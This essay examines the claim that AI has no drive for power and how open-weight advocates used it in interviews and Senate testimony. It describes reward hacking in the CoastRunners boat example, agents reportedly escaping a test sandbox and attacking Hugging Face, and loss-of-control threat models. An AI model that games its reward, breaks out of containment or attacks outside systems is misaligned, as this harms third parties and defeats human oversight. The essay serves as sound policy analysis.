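# The claim that AI has no drive for power, in open-weight lobbying and policy testimony

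## The claim, and how it bears on the release of AI models

The no-drive claim is the view that AI systems, however intelligent, have no urge for power or survival unless someone builds it in. Some of its best-known defenders also want developers to stay free to publish powerful models for anyone to download. The two positions seem to fit together, because if no model would try to escape human control, there is little point in requiring developers to test for that before release. Whether this inference holds is a separate question from whether anyone has presented it to a lawmaker. Both questions depend on what it means to publish a model and on a distinction between two kinds of harm.

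### What publishing a model involves

An AI model uses a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets these numbers, and they hold whatever the model has learned. Many developers keep the weights private and let customers send requests through a website or a programming interface. The developer of an open-weight model puts the weights online, so that anyone can run and alter it. People often call such models "open source", but *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the research with guidance from more than 100 experts, uses "open-weight" instead because most developers hold back the training data and code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). In October 2026, Meta released an open-weight version of its Muse Spark model that has 816 billion parameters and can run on two Apple desktop computers, according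 to CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks*.

*Background*, a chapter in a 2024 report on open weights by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the US Commerce Department, describes three consequences of publishing a model's weights. First, anyone can customise the model, for example by fine-tuning it (training it further on new data), which takes far less skill and computing power than building a model from nothing. People can also use fine-tuning to remove the model's safeguards, and then share the altered copy. Second, the developer can no longer see what users do with the model or cut off their access. Third, people can run the model on their own machines, so their requests don't have to go through a provider.

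No one can undo the release of an open model. A hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the model down, which deters casual users, but copies survive on private disks and peer-to-peer networks. The French company Mistral AI published its Mixtral 8x7b model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. A developer that finds a flaw in an open model can only publish a fix and hope that people install it, whereas a company can correct a closed model for every user at once. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a joint document from the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls release one-directional because a company can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

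That is why much of the argument concerns the moment of release. A release rule is a legal duty that a developer must meet before or when it makes a model available, as opposed to a rule on particular uses. It could require tests for dangerous capabilities, including tests on copies that evaluators have deliberately fine-tuned for harm. It could also require access for outside auditors, release in stages to widening circles of users, or, at its strictest, that the developer withhold the weights. Legislators can also exempt open models. The European Union's AI Act combines both approaches, exempting open-source models from certain documentation duties only if they pose no systemic risk, as TechCentral.ie's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* explains. For the United States, NTIA's *Policy Approaches and Recommendations* weighed restriction, monitoring and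 active promotion of openness, and advised against restriction. It also noted that the evidence that would justify withholding a model may appear only after its release.

### Misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person causes by using an AI system as a tool, for example when a fraudster has it write phishing emails or a hacker has it search a network for weak points. Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts against the intentions of those responsible for it and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Bengio and colleagues class misuse under malicious use and loss of control under malfunctions, and they discuss only severe cases of loss of control, in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about such cases. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities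 or that monitoring will catch them.

On this account, three conditions must hold at once. The system needs sufficient capabilities, such as deceiving its overseers or copying itself to new hardware. It needs a propensity to use them against human intentions. And people must have deployed it with enough access and permissions to do damage. The no-drive claim addresses only propensity, and only part of that, because Bengio and colleagues name two sources of a harmful propensity. Somebody may design or instruct a system to undermine control, out of malice or conviction. Or the system may be misaligned, tending to behave in ways that conflict with what its developers or users intended. Deliberate instruction blurs the line between misuse and loss of control, because a person who orders a model to evade every attempt at shutdown is misusing it, and the result may still be a system that nobody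 controls.

Open weights are directly linked to misuse, because users can easily remove safeguards and are hard for developers to monitor. The link to loss of control is less direct. Bengio and colleagues mention it almost in passing, noting that companies building on an open model inherit its flaws, which could include an ability to evade monitoring systems.

### The argument of 2019

*Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), a short article on Scientific American's blog network, states the no-drive claim compactly. Anthony Zador, a professor of neuroscience at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, wrote it with Yann LeCun, a professor of computer science at New York University who was then also chief AI scientist at Facebook. They argue against the assumption, familiar from films, that a sufficiently intelligent machine would do whatever it must to survive and so end up ruling over people.

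Zador and LeCun think that assumption comes from confusing intelligence with ambition. Humans tend to link the two because intelligence helped individual primates win social dominance and leave offspring. But Zador and LeCun define intelligence as only the ability to acquire and apply knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, and this ability doesn't determine what the goal is. Animals' goals come from natural selection, which built survival and reproduction into even the simplest nervous systems. AI systems did not evolve this way, so Zador and LeCun argue that they have no survival instinct and no resulting impulse to dominate, and that their intelligence "can serve whatever goals we set for it".

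Zador and LeCun support the claim with examples from other species. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without clear hierarchies, while the males fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Orangutans live largely alone, and the females do not seek rank. Zador and LeCun infer that dominance-seeking is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. The examples support the point that a creature can be intelligent without wanting to rule. They are weaker support for the claim about machines, because evolution fixed the goals of all these animals, and Zador and LeCun say almost nothing about how an AI system gets its goals except that people set them.

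The claim is also narrower than the article's title might suggest, because Zador and LeCun deny only that AI would take over by accident. They expect people to weaponise AI, and they accept that armies of superintelligent robots might fight a third world war, but they insist that the robots would remain under human command. They also list economic disruption, failures in life-critical applications and unforeseen risks as dangers. The article does not discuss open release or regulation, which is unsurprising because it came out more than three years before Meta's first Llama model.

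### From the claim to a rule on release

Getting from there to a conclusion about release takes a longer argument. Spelled out, it runs like this:

1. Loss of control requires an AI system that wants power or survival.
2. AI systems have no such want unless someone builds it in.
3. So misuse is the only harm that a release rule needs to address.
4. Regulators should judge misuse by marginal risk, the risk a released model adds beyond what existing tools, such as web search or closed models, already allow.
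5. So a developer should not have to test for loss of control before releasing a model.

Advocates state step 2 outright but mostly take step 1 for granted. Zador and LeCun argue that intelligence brings no drive for power and treat this as an answer to the fear of takeover, which works only if a takeover needs such a drive. LeCun argued the same way in a 2024 interview for TIME. When the journalist Billy Perrigo asked why he had called existential risk preposterous, he began by calling it a fallacy that an intelligent system wants to take control. Critics usually attack step 1, arguing that a system might seek power as an instrumental goal, that is, because power helps with whatever else it pursues.

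From step 3 on, readers have to fill in parts of the argument themselves. The dangers that remain in the 2019 article include failures as well as bad actors, so the article does not support the word "only". In the interview with Perrigo, LeCun also allowed that AI might behave badly through bad design as well as through someone's deliberate choice. He answered that smarter, good AI systems would take it down, which is an argument for a counterforce rather than a claim that trouble must begin with a malicious person.

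Step 4 has a serious literature that does not depend on the no-drive claim. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase societal risk "by intentional misuse" beyond closed models or older technologies. Joelle Pineau of Meta was one of its 25 authors. An analyst using the paper's method identifies the threat, how much of it exists without open models, and what defences exist. The analyst then looks for evidence of added risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and sets out the uncertainties. The group applied the method in early 2024 and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, with the models of that time, and considerable for digitally altered sexual images of real people.

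The method, though, starts by identifying malicious actors and their resources, so it has no obvious place for a system that gets out of hand with nobody behind it. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues put "speculative AI takeover scenarios" outside the scope of the paper. They also warn that the framework is not a complete basis for release decisions and does not account for dangers that nobody yet understands.

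NTIA adopted a wider definition that covers any additional risks and benefits of widely available weights, whatever their cause, compared with closed models or with other technologies. Loss of control would count under this definition if open release made the danger greater, but not if the danger were the same for open and closed models. Meta, in its comment to the agency, asked for a comparison against the same two baselines. The misuse-only definition excludes loss of control before anyone looks at evidence, while the wider one requires someone to find out whether openness makes a difference. NTIA added that marginal analysis does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe model just because equally unsafe ones exist. Bengio and colleagues also warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable alone, can add up over successive releases.

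Neither the 2019 article nor the marginal-risk paper contains step 5. Tse and colleagues come closest, without relying on the no-drive claim. They leave loss of control off their list of open-weight risks because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes it worse than proprietary release does, and they commit to adding it if such evidence appears. They still adopt the "red lines" (outcomes a developer must treat as unacceptable) of a companion framework for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and those red lines include loss of control. Their reasoning is about the difference that openness makes, so it is compatible with thinking that every advanced model, open or closed, might seek power.

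### Who argues for open weights

Three organisations recur in the policy record. Meta has used open models to win over developers and put pressure on rivals that sell access to closed ones, according to Perrigo, but TechCentral.ie reports that it now keeps its more advanced Muse Wonder model closed. Andreessen Horowitz, or a16z, is a Silicon Valley venture capital firm that has invested in companies that publish open models or build on them, including Mistral. The AI Alliance is a coalition for open AI development that IBM and Meta launched in December 2023. Fortune (2023) listed chip makers, universities and start-ups such as Hugging Face among its members.

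### Sorting the documents

Advocates seldom spell out all five steps, so people can easily read the no-drive claim into any text whose author opposes restrictions. Sorting the documents into three groups guards against that. In an explicit statement, the author says that AI lacks a drive for power, dominance or survival. In a substitute argument, the author sets loss of control aside for another reason, such as that it is speculative, distant or unsupported by data. In the third group, silence, the author never raises the subject.

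The 2019 article is an explicit statement. The framework by Tse and colleagues contains a substitute argument, and so does the paper by Kapoor and colleagues, though that classification rests on one adjective in a footnote. LeCun's written statement to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, *Testimony of Yann LeCun* (2023), is harder to classify. He defended open release but granted that not every model can or should be open. He mentioned bad actors, with phishing and misinformation as examples. He also stressed how far the best systems were from human intelligence, and observed that a child can learn to clear the dinner table when domestic robots cannot. That last point could have served as a substitute argument, but he did not use it against loss of control, which he did not mention, so the written testimony belongs under silence.

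LeCun put his name to the no-drive claim in 2019 and repeated it to a reporter in early 2024, but he left it out of a prepared statement to senators. When a claim appears in interviews but not in the formal record, lawmakers who relied on that record did not get the claim from it. Such an omission does not show what the author believed or why they left the claim out. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by people with no evident stake in the matter, also treats open-weight models as a misuse concern and covers loss of control in a separate entry, together with the automation of AI development.

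Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has argued for open weights while granting, at least in passing, the possibility that the no-drive claim rules out. In August 2026 he published an essay in favour of open-source AI that warned against superintelligence under the control of a few companies, governments or "AI itself", and offered wide distribution as the remedy (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*, Associated Press).

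## What advocates said in interviews, essays and posts

The plainest public statements of the no-drive claim come from Marc Andreessen, who co-founded a16z, and LeCun, who was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he gave his best-known interviews on the subject. Both favour open models and have argued against regulating AI development, but their versions of the claim differ. Andreessen denies that AI has goals at all, while LeCun says it has whatever goals people give it. Only Andreessen makes the claim part of a sustained case against regulation.

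### Andreessen's essay of June 2023

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on a16z's website, Andreessen calls the fear that AI will decide to kill humanity "a profound category error". He argues that billions of years of evolution primed animals to fight for survival, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you", he writes, because it is not alive and will no more come alive than a toaster will. Fortune (2023) highlighted the same lines and also quoted him calling AI just "a technical development".

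Andreessen's "doesn't want" can mean two things. If he means only that software has no feelings or urges, he may well be right, but software can still select actions because they bring about a result, and that is enough to make harm possible. If he means that software never selects actions in this way, a chess program is a counterexample, since it has no desires in the human sense yet reliably picks moves that trap the opponent's king. The toaster comparison doesn't help to decide between the two readings, because a toaster doesn't select actions at all.

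He also calls the opposing view unscientific, asking what its testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. Those were reasonable questions in 2023, but he names no observation that would count against his own view either.

Andreessen ties the claim to regulation. He rejects four of the five risks he discusses: that AI will kill everyone, ruin society with harmful output, take all the jobs, or cause crippling inequality. He accepts the fifth, that it will help bad people do bad things, and later adds the danger that China might win the race for AI. He thinks existing law is nearly enough to deal with misuse, because hacking the Pentagon or making a bioweapon is already a crime. If someone finds a new harmful use, he says, "we ban that use". He adds that defenders can use AI too. He thinks stopping the technology from spreading would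 take a world government monitoring every computer, since anyone can learn to build AI from free courses and open-source code.

His closing plan follows from this. According to The Decoder's *Will AI save the world?*, he wants open-source AI to spread without barriers and does not want big companies to win a government-protected cartel "due to incorrect claims of AI risk". Of the well-known public statements, this comes closest to the five-step argument from the no-drive claim to a conclusion about release. He denies that AI has a drive for power, reduces the dangers of the technology itself to misuse, and concludes that government should regulate harmful uses and leave the models alone. He skips only the comparison of marginal risk, relying on criminal law instead.

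Yet Andreessen's case against regulation does not depend on the claim that AI has no drive for power. Early in the essay he borrows a story economists tell about Prohibition, in which sincere "Baptists" wanted to ban alcohol and "Bootleggers" stood to profit from the ban. In AI, the Baptists are the people who sincerely believe in catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the companies that want protection from competitors. He says the bootleggers win such contests, and gives the example of the banking reforms that followed the 2008 crisis, after which the largest banks grew even larger. He says this happens "even when the Baptists are right", so by his account safety rules would serve the incumbents whether or not AI was dangerous.

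The firm has continued to promote the essay's argument. a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023) is a podcast conversation from the same month between Andreessen and Casado, a partner at the firm. a16z re-released it in January 2026 with a summary that still paired a preference for open markets over regulation with the view that fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced.

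### LeCun in the Financial Times

In October 2023, shortly before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, LeCun told the Financial Times that the idea of AI killing humanity, whether by design or by default, was "preposterous". He thought science fiction had conditioned people to expect machines to take control once they became smarter than humans. "Intelligence has nothing to do with a desire to dominate," he said. "It's not even true for humans." He argued that if the smartest humans did want to dominate others, Albert Einstein and other scientists would have been rich and powerful, which they were not.

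Taken literally, the Einstein example doesn't separate wanting power from having it, and plenty of people want power but fail to get it. Read more charitably, the argument is that if intelligence supplied both the wish to rule and the means, the cleverest people would be in charge, and they aren't. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks intelligence alone turns a creature into a ruler, but it doesn't rule out an intelligent system seeking power for some other reason.

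In the same interview, LeCun called regulating AI research and development "incredibly counterproductive" and accused some leading companies of seeking "regulatory capture under the guise of AI safety". He argued that early rules would entrench the big companies and stifle competition, and that the internet had flourished because it stayed open and decentralised. He also compared regulating advanced AI in 2023 to regulating jet airliners in 1925, before anyone had invented them. His claim that AI has no drive for power appears a few paragraphs away in the article, but he never derives one position from the other there.

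LeCun also argued that the debate on existential risk was "very premature" until someone had a design for a system that could rival a cat's ability to learn. That argument stops applying as the technology improves, whereas the no-drive claim is supposed to hold for machines of any intelligence. LeCun evidently wanted to make both arguments, since he expected machines to surpass humans in most domains one day and said that they would still be "under our control".

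In the interview, LeCun suggested that people could keep AI systems under control by encoding "moral character" into them, in the way that they enact laws to govern human behaviour. Andreessen treats safety as a consequence of what software is, but LeCun's version of the claim depends on work that nobody has done yet, so it is partly a forecast about engineering.

### The posts about lobbying

On X at the end of October 2023, LeCun accused OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "massive corporate lobbying" and attempting regulatory capture, according to Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. He warned that if they succeeded, the result would be a "catastrophe" in which a small number of companies controlled AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do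 more harm than good* (2023). He added that talk of hypothetical dangers drew attention away from present ones such as worker exploitation and data theft.

In these posts, he argues for openness because of who would control the platforms. He expects AI systems to become the repository of all human knowledge and culture, and he thinks only open platforms would let everyone contribute to them. He also wrote that AI is not "some natural phenomenon beyond our control", because the people who build it have agency in building the right things, and he called for objectives and guardrails that would make it "safe and controllable". This is related to the claim that AI has no drive for power, but the quoted passages do not include that claim itself.

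Tangermann placed the Einstein quotation beside the posts. A few months later, a podcast host made a similar pairing in the introduction to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*. He describes LeCun as a big proponent of open-source AI and, two sentences later, as someone who believes that AI will not escape human control or dominate people. People who read or heard such coverage could easily conclude that LeCun defended open release because he thought machines have no urge to rule, but in the posts he defended it because he feared concentrated corporate power.

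### Perrigo's objections

LeCun faced the closest public questioning on the claim in an interview he gave to TIME on 26 January 2024. Perrigo first asked whether Meta should keep publishing its models as they approached human-level intelligence. "The first-order answer is yes," LeCun said. He argued that AI assistants would come to mediate everything people read and learn, and that the world needed a diversity of assistants for the same reason it needed a diverse press.

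Perrigo then asked about misuse. LeCun said a new report from the RAND Corporation, a research institute, had found that current systems made it no easier to devise a bioweapon. These systems only repeated what was in their public training data, he said, "which means you can get it from Google". He limited this argument from marginal risk to current systems, adding that future ones were "a different story". For those, he relied on good actors making faster progress than bad ones.

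The conversation turned to existential risk only after both of those answers. LeCun said that the smartest humans do not want to dominate the others. Perrigo replied that people with the urge to dominate are the ones who end up in power. LeCun answered that Perrigo surely knew many brilliant problem-solvers, LeCun among them, who had no desire to be anyone's boss, and that this desire was not correlated with intelligence at all. Perrigo said, "But it is correlated with domination." LeCun then repeated the evolutionary account from his 2019 article, again using orangutans as the example of animals that lack the drive. Perrigo replied that this was why humans, and not orangutans, were the dominant species.

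LeCun replied with his central argument, that AI systems will be subservient however smart they become, because "we set their goals". He said that building in a goal of domination would be stupid and useless, and that nobody would buy the product.

LeCun's reply doesn't quite answer Perrigo's objection that a rare trait can still decide who rules, because those who have it compete for power and the rest don't. LeCun offered facts about the typical intelligent person and an account of where the trait comes from. Both could be correct and a single exception could still cause the trouble. Open release makes the objection harder to dismiss, because it changes who "we" refers to in "we set their goals". With a closed model, "we" is the company and, within limits, its customers, but once the weights are public it is everyone who has a copy and the skill to retrain it.

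Perrigo next asked about a human with the urge to dominate who programs that goal into an AI. LeCun again answered that good AI systems would counter it, and compared them to police and armies. Perrigo objected that the comparison fails in a world of open-source AI, where nobody would have the monopoly on force that a state gives its police and soldiers. It was thus Perrigo who connected the no-drive claim to open release. LeCun responded that Americans can buy a gun anywhere. Asked whether that was going well, he said that guns were a much bigger danger to the inhabitants of North America than AI.

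He ended by conceding that there are "millions of ways" to build AI that would be bad or dangerous, but said what matters is whether there is a way for it to go right. He expected that finding one would be a long and arduous process of adding safety guardrails to ever more powerful systems. His argument now relied on careful engineering and on good systems outmatching bad ones, and no longer on AI lacking a drive for power. In his newsletter, Perrigo described himself as agnostic on existential risk. He said he had pressed the point because AI can be dangerous without being superintelligent, as with "stupid AIs implemented poorly."

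### The claim at its strongest

Neither man ever set out the whole case in one place, and it is stronger than any single quotation suggests. Their argument, pieced together, is that anyone who predicts machines will seek power must explain where that desire would come from. Intelligence doesn't produce it, since many brilliant people show no interest in ruling anyone. Evolution produced it in humans by rewarding rank within a group, but AI systems never had to compete for mates or status. The only other possible source is the developers, who have no reason to build it in and a commercial reason not to, because their customers want an assistant that does as it is told.

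LeCun said in a keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week that everyone will be like a manager, followed around by a staff of digital helpers. Belshaw (2026) published a transcript in *On the importance of Open Source AI*. The comparison fits LeCun's argument, because employees often know far more than their managers and very few of them try to take power from them.

This argument is persuasive against the film scenario in which a machine suddenly develops ambitions. The comparison with humans and the evolutionary account show that intelligence can exist without ambition, but whether it will in the machines companies build depends mostly on how well those companies can choose what their systems pursue. LeCun's point about the market is also narrower than it looks. Nobody would buy an assistant with a drive to rule the world, but plenty of customers would pay for one that keeps going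 when something blocks its way.

### Personal belief and company policy

Interviews and posts are good evidence of what a speaker believes and how he wants the public to see a dispute. The Decoder argued that LeCun's statements probably reflect his own beliefs and not Meta's corporate strategy, because a researcher that respected could choose his employer and may even have started the company's open-source policy himself. That seems right, since he made the no-drive claim in 2019, more than three years before Meta's first Llama model. The Decoder also noted that Meta stood to gain if developers everywhere adopted its models as a standard, but LeCun could still have been sincere.

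The same remarks are poor evidence of a company's formal position. LeCun, Meta's most famous advocate of openness, told his UN audience that he had tried to persuade Meta's leadership to play an important part in an international effort to train a shared open model, but that this "didn't quite fly". He could not commit Meta to his own version of openness. Andreessen speaks with more authority for a16z because he co-founded the firm and published on its website, and he ends his essay by pledging the support of "my firm and I" to the engineers who build AI. But he was addressing the public, not an agency or a legislature. The evidence of what a company asked of government is in its filings and in what its representatives said on its behalf. It is harder still to establish whether any of this changed a vote, and newspaper quotations are not enough to show that it did.

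### LeCun after Meta

LeCun announced in November 2025 that he was leaving Meta to form a start-up (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang 'inexperienced'*). He has continued to dismiss fears of AI since then, but his reported remarks rely on arguments other than the claim that AI has no drive for power. In the UN keynote, he described his opponents as people who want to restrict access because "bad people will do bad things with it", such as cyberattacks or bioweapons. He called these dangers "very widely overstated" and compared limits on access to limits on the printing press in the fifteenth century. He did not mention machines escaping control, so the speech is classed here as silent on that subject.

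LeCun gave Fortune a more direct answer after OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Forlini (2026) published it on 1 October in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. Constantin (2026) reported in *'I think he's completely deluded'* that LeCun blamed leaks in the sandboxes, the sealed-off environments in which developers test their systems. *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026) gives more of his reasoning. LeCun said that the agents were doing exactly what people had asked of them, that the sandboxes had holes and terrible designs, and that such incidents are entirely preventable. He remained more worried about regulatory capture than about extinction.

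LeCun's diagnosis is consistent with the no-drive claim and may be the best defence of it available after that summer, because an agent needs no ambition to get out of a faulty sandbox. But if agents with no urge for power attacked an outside company during an ordinary test, then lacking that urge was not enough to stop them, and the sandbox that was supposed to stop them failed. The diagnosis is therefore an argument for better containment. That is awkward for an advocate of open weights, since anyone who downloads a model has to supply their own sandbox or do without one.

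LeCun returned to the subject in Seoul on 12 October (박, 2026, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*). He called an AI takeover science fiction because current systems are not smart enough to control humanity, and because progress comes gradually across many fields, so no all-powerful machine could suddenly appear. He also said that developers can fine-tune language models not to give dangerous answers, and that with proper safety standards building AI is safer than building jets. The point about fine-tuning holds for closed models, but users of an open model can fine-tune the safeguard away. In 2023 he had used jets to illustrate why it was too early for rules, whereas in Seoul he used them to illustrate how safe a technology can be once it has standards.

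The no-drive claim also appeared elsewhere that summer, in responses to the Hugging Face attack that Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* collected from users of the social network Bluesky. One user called it a category error to see intent in what the agents did, writing that "the only intent comes from the prompt that starts the action". The columnist, who discloses having a fiancé at Anthropic, replied that the models broke into another company because developers train them to achieve objectives, and that the models are going to ever greater lengths to do so. Nothing in the column suggests that these users were arguing about open weights, and people can hold the no-drive claim without any stake in release rules.

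### Zuckerberg in the summer of 2026

The attack also gave advocates of open weights a new argument. Hugging Face had been unable to defend itself with the leading American closed models because their cybersecurity abilities were restricted, so it had turned to Chinese open models. Within days, a coalition led by the chip maker Nvidia published a letter arguing that open models strengthen defenders, Platformer reported. The signatories admitted that developers can't control a model's weights after releasing them, and that altered versions are hard to trace. OpenAI and Google added their names later. Zuckerberg contributed one sentence: "Open source is a positive and important force."

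That sentence expresses no view about what AI wants, and the argument from defence doesn't depend on one. Zuckerberg's essay of the following month went further and warned about "AI itself". LeCun and Andreessen tell the public not to fear a machine that seizes control, but Zuckerberg treats such a machine as one more reason to spread the technology widely. That argument would be somewhat weaker if AI had no drive for power.

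## What was said to the United States Congress

In 2023, newspapers carried the claim that AI has no drive for power, but senators heard different arguments from people on the same side of the debate. LeCun did not make the claim when he testified to the Senate Intelligence Committee in September, even after the chairman brought up the murderous computer in a science-fiction film. In December, three sceptics of AI catastrophe left it out of their written statements to a Senate forum on doomsday scenarios. All four used other arguments, which support weaker conclusions. For example, a lack of data about loss of control is a reason to collect some, but it does not justify dropping the question, as proof that AI cannot seek power would.

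### LeCun before the Intelligence Committee

*Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) is the official transcript of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's hearing on AI and national security, held on 19 September 2023. LeCun testified alongside Benjamin Jensen, a defence scholar, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI. The senators worried mostly about who would use the technology. Mark Warner, the chairman, said that publishing the weights of highly capable models helps foreign governments as much as start-ups and hobbyists. He thought elections and financial markets faced the most immediate threat. Marco Rubio, the vice chairman, feared that an authoritarian government might start a war on the flawed advice of its own AI.

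LeCun mainly had to answer the charge that open release arms adversaries. Ding made a mild version of this charge, agreeing that openness helps a technology spread but saying he was "less convinced" that it was the best way to reduce harm from specific, powerful models. He said a company that offers a model only through a programming interface can set rules for its use, and that OpenAI had used this control to keep Chinese developers off ChatGPT. LeCun argued that AI would become basic infrastructure, like the internet. He said open platforms are safer and easier to customise, and that the United States gains most from them because its industry picks up new ideas so quickly.

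In his written testimony, LeCun recommended the open sharing of "current technologies", which leaves room for a different policy later. He went further when Senator Jon Ossoff asked what exactly he was proposing. He said the government should not require openness but should not regulate it "out of existence" either. He acknowledged that some people expect future AI to be too dangerous to make accessible, and replied that openness is the way to make it safe. He then described a time, perhaps a decade or two away, when AI reaches human level and everyone has "a staff of artificial people" who may be smarter than they are. He added that he was used to working with people smarter than himself.

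This is the closest he came to the no-drive claim. The picture makes sense only if the artificial staff stay subordinate, but he did not give the senators the reasons he gave in interviews for expecting that. The danger he named was private control of the systems that will hold human knowledge, which he called "too dangerous". He raised the same danger in later posts on X.

Senator Martin Heinrich asked whether any developer's safety team could tell if publishing a model was a good idea. LeCun answered that Meta had given the first LLaMA model only to vetted researchers and had barred commercial use. Other open language models had been around for three years by then, he said, and "the harm has not materialized so far". For Llama 2, he said, Meta removed the most toxic material from the training data. A separate group spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce dangerous content,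 and hackers at the DefCon conference also tried. Meta then fine-tuned the model so that "whatever was bad was fixed", and offered bounties to anyone who found further weaknesses.

Every check on this list tests for bad content that a user might coax out of the model, not for things the model might do unprompted, which is understandable for a 2023 chatbot that could do little except write. In December, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton, told senators that people had easily removed Llama 2's safety protections. Bengio (2023), in *Written Statement of Professor Yoshua Bengio*, put the cost of doing so at a few hundred dollars.

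### The boat and HAL

Loss of control came up incidentally at the hearing, when Ossoff asked Ding what could go wrong if AI spread through the economy too quickly. Ding mentioned disinformation, then a risk nobody had yet raised: programmers may reward a system for the wrong thing. He gave the example of a program that had to get a boat around a course as fast as possible. According to Ding, it learned that the quickest way to collect points was to crash the boat immediately.

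OpenAI published the real case in 2016, after training a program to play CoastRunners, a video game in which boats race around a course. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more of a numerical reward, with the game's score as the reward. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for making progress around it. The program found a lagoon where it could circle endlessly and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored about 20 per cent more than human players on average. Crashing earned no points, but the program did not learn to avoid it because the score included no penalty for it.

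Warner returned to the example at the end of the hearing but misstated it, saying the boat was supposed to destroy enemies and chose to ram them. His staff corrected him a few minutes later. He still drew the right lesson, that a program may solve a problem in a way no programmer thought of. He called this "only one step away from HAL", the ship's computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Then he asked all three witnesses whether the country should trust vendors alone to test their systems.

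That is a long step, because the boat program had no information about anything outside its game and did nothing to prevent anyone from switching it off. It does illustrate that software can work against its makers' intentions even when nobody has given it a bad motive and it has no urges. Supporters and critics of the no-drive claim disagree about whether a more capable system could do the same on a larger scale.

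LeCun answered first. He agreed that products such as driver assistance and medical image software need regulation. He said that social networks had found countermeasures to most of their unforeseen side effects, and that many of those countermeasures now relied on AI. He recycled what he called an old joke, saying that "the good guy with AI is better than the bad guy with AI". He warned against judging the future by the limits of current language models, which in his view could neither plan nor reason. He and others were working on what he called objective-driven AI, which would plan its answers to satisfy "a number of constraints and guardrails" and be "more controllable, more secure, more useful, smarter". He said this progress would probably come over the next decade, but he could not say exactly when.

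This answer belongs with the substitute arguments, because LeCun promised that engineers would build controllable systems and made no claim about what AI wants. Warner's mention of HAL gave LeCun a clear opening to say that AI has no drive for power. He did not say so then, though he did to the Financial Times the next month. Warner had asked about testing, not motives, so LeCun may simply have been answering the question.

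LeCun's design does not fully answer the boat example. The program already had an objective, and that objective caused the problem. A constraint against ramming other boats would have stopped the ramming, but someone would have had to think of it first, and Warner doubted that programmers can think of everything. Better planning might even make the problem worse, since a better planner finds more ways to satisfy an instruction without doing what its author meant. LeCun's design could still improve on current models if engineers could read the constraints and correct them, but anyone who downloaded an open model could also correct or remove them.

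The answer also relied on a future design to settle a question about present releases. Nobody had built an objective-driven system that worked in the real world, so the senators could not use its virtues to decide what to require of models that companies were publishing in 2023. The weakness of existing models was reassuring only temporarily, because less than three years later OpenAI's agents were able to break out of a test environment and attack another company.

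Warner told LeCun that he still seemed to want to leave the decision to the companies. The other two witnesses, Jensen and Ding, did not want that. Jensen wanted something like the Food and Drug Administration for AI. Ding said that in the boat case "everybody was trying to do the right thing" and an accident happened anyway. He suggested that laboratories such as Meta's let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training to see how its abilities and behaviour change.

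### A forum on doomsday scenarios

Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer had meanwhile started a series of meetings called AI Insight Forums because he thought traditional committee hearings were not enough (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). At the eighth, on 6 December 2023, he set aside one hour for the long-term risks of AI and another for possible solutions (Schumer, 2023, *Senator Schumer Opening Statement*). The guest list included Bengio, Casado of a16z, and Malo Bourgon, who ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (Office of Senator Chuck Schumer, *Statements From The Eighth Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*).

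Casado's written statement to the senators doesn't argue that machines have no wish to take over. He knew the argument, since he had discussed Andreessen's essay with Andreessen on the firm's podcast that June. Casado (2023), in *The Greatest Technological Risks in the AI Era*, instead objects that people who predict the end of humanity do so with "minimal or no data to substantiate their claims". He thinks such predictions could lead to misguided regulation and draw attention away from real problems such as cybersecurity and consumer data protection.

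Casado spends most of the statement defending open source. He argues that restrictions would make software less secure, hand control of AI to a few large corporations, and shut out academic researchers who can't afford to build their own models. He adds that heavy regulation would help China. He opposes licensing for AI developers because he expects established companies to exploit it against start-ups. Like LeCun in his posts on X, Casado is arguing about who should hold power over AI.

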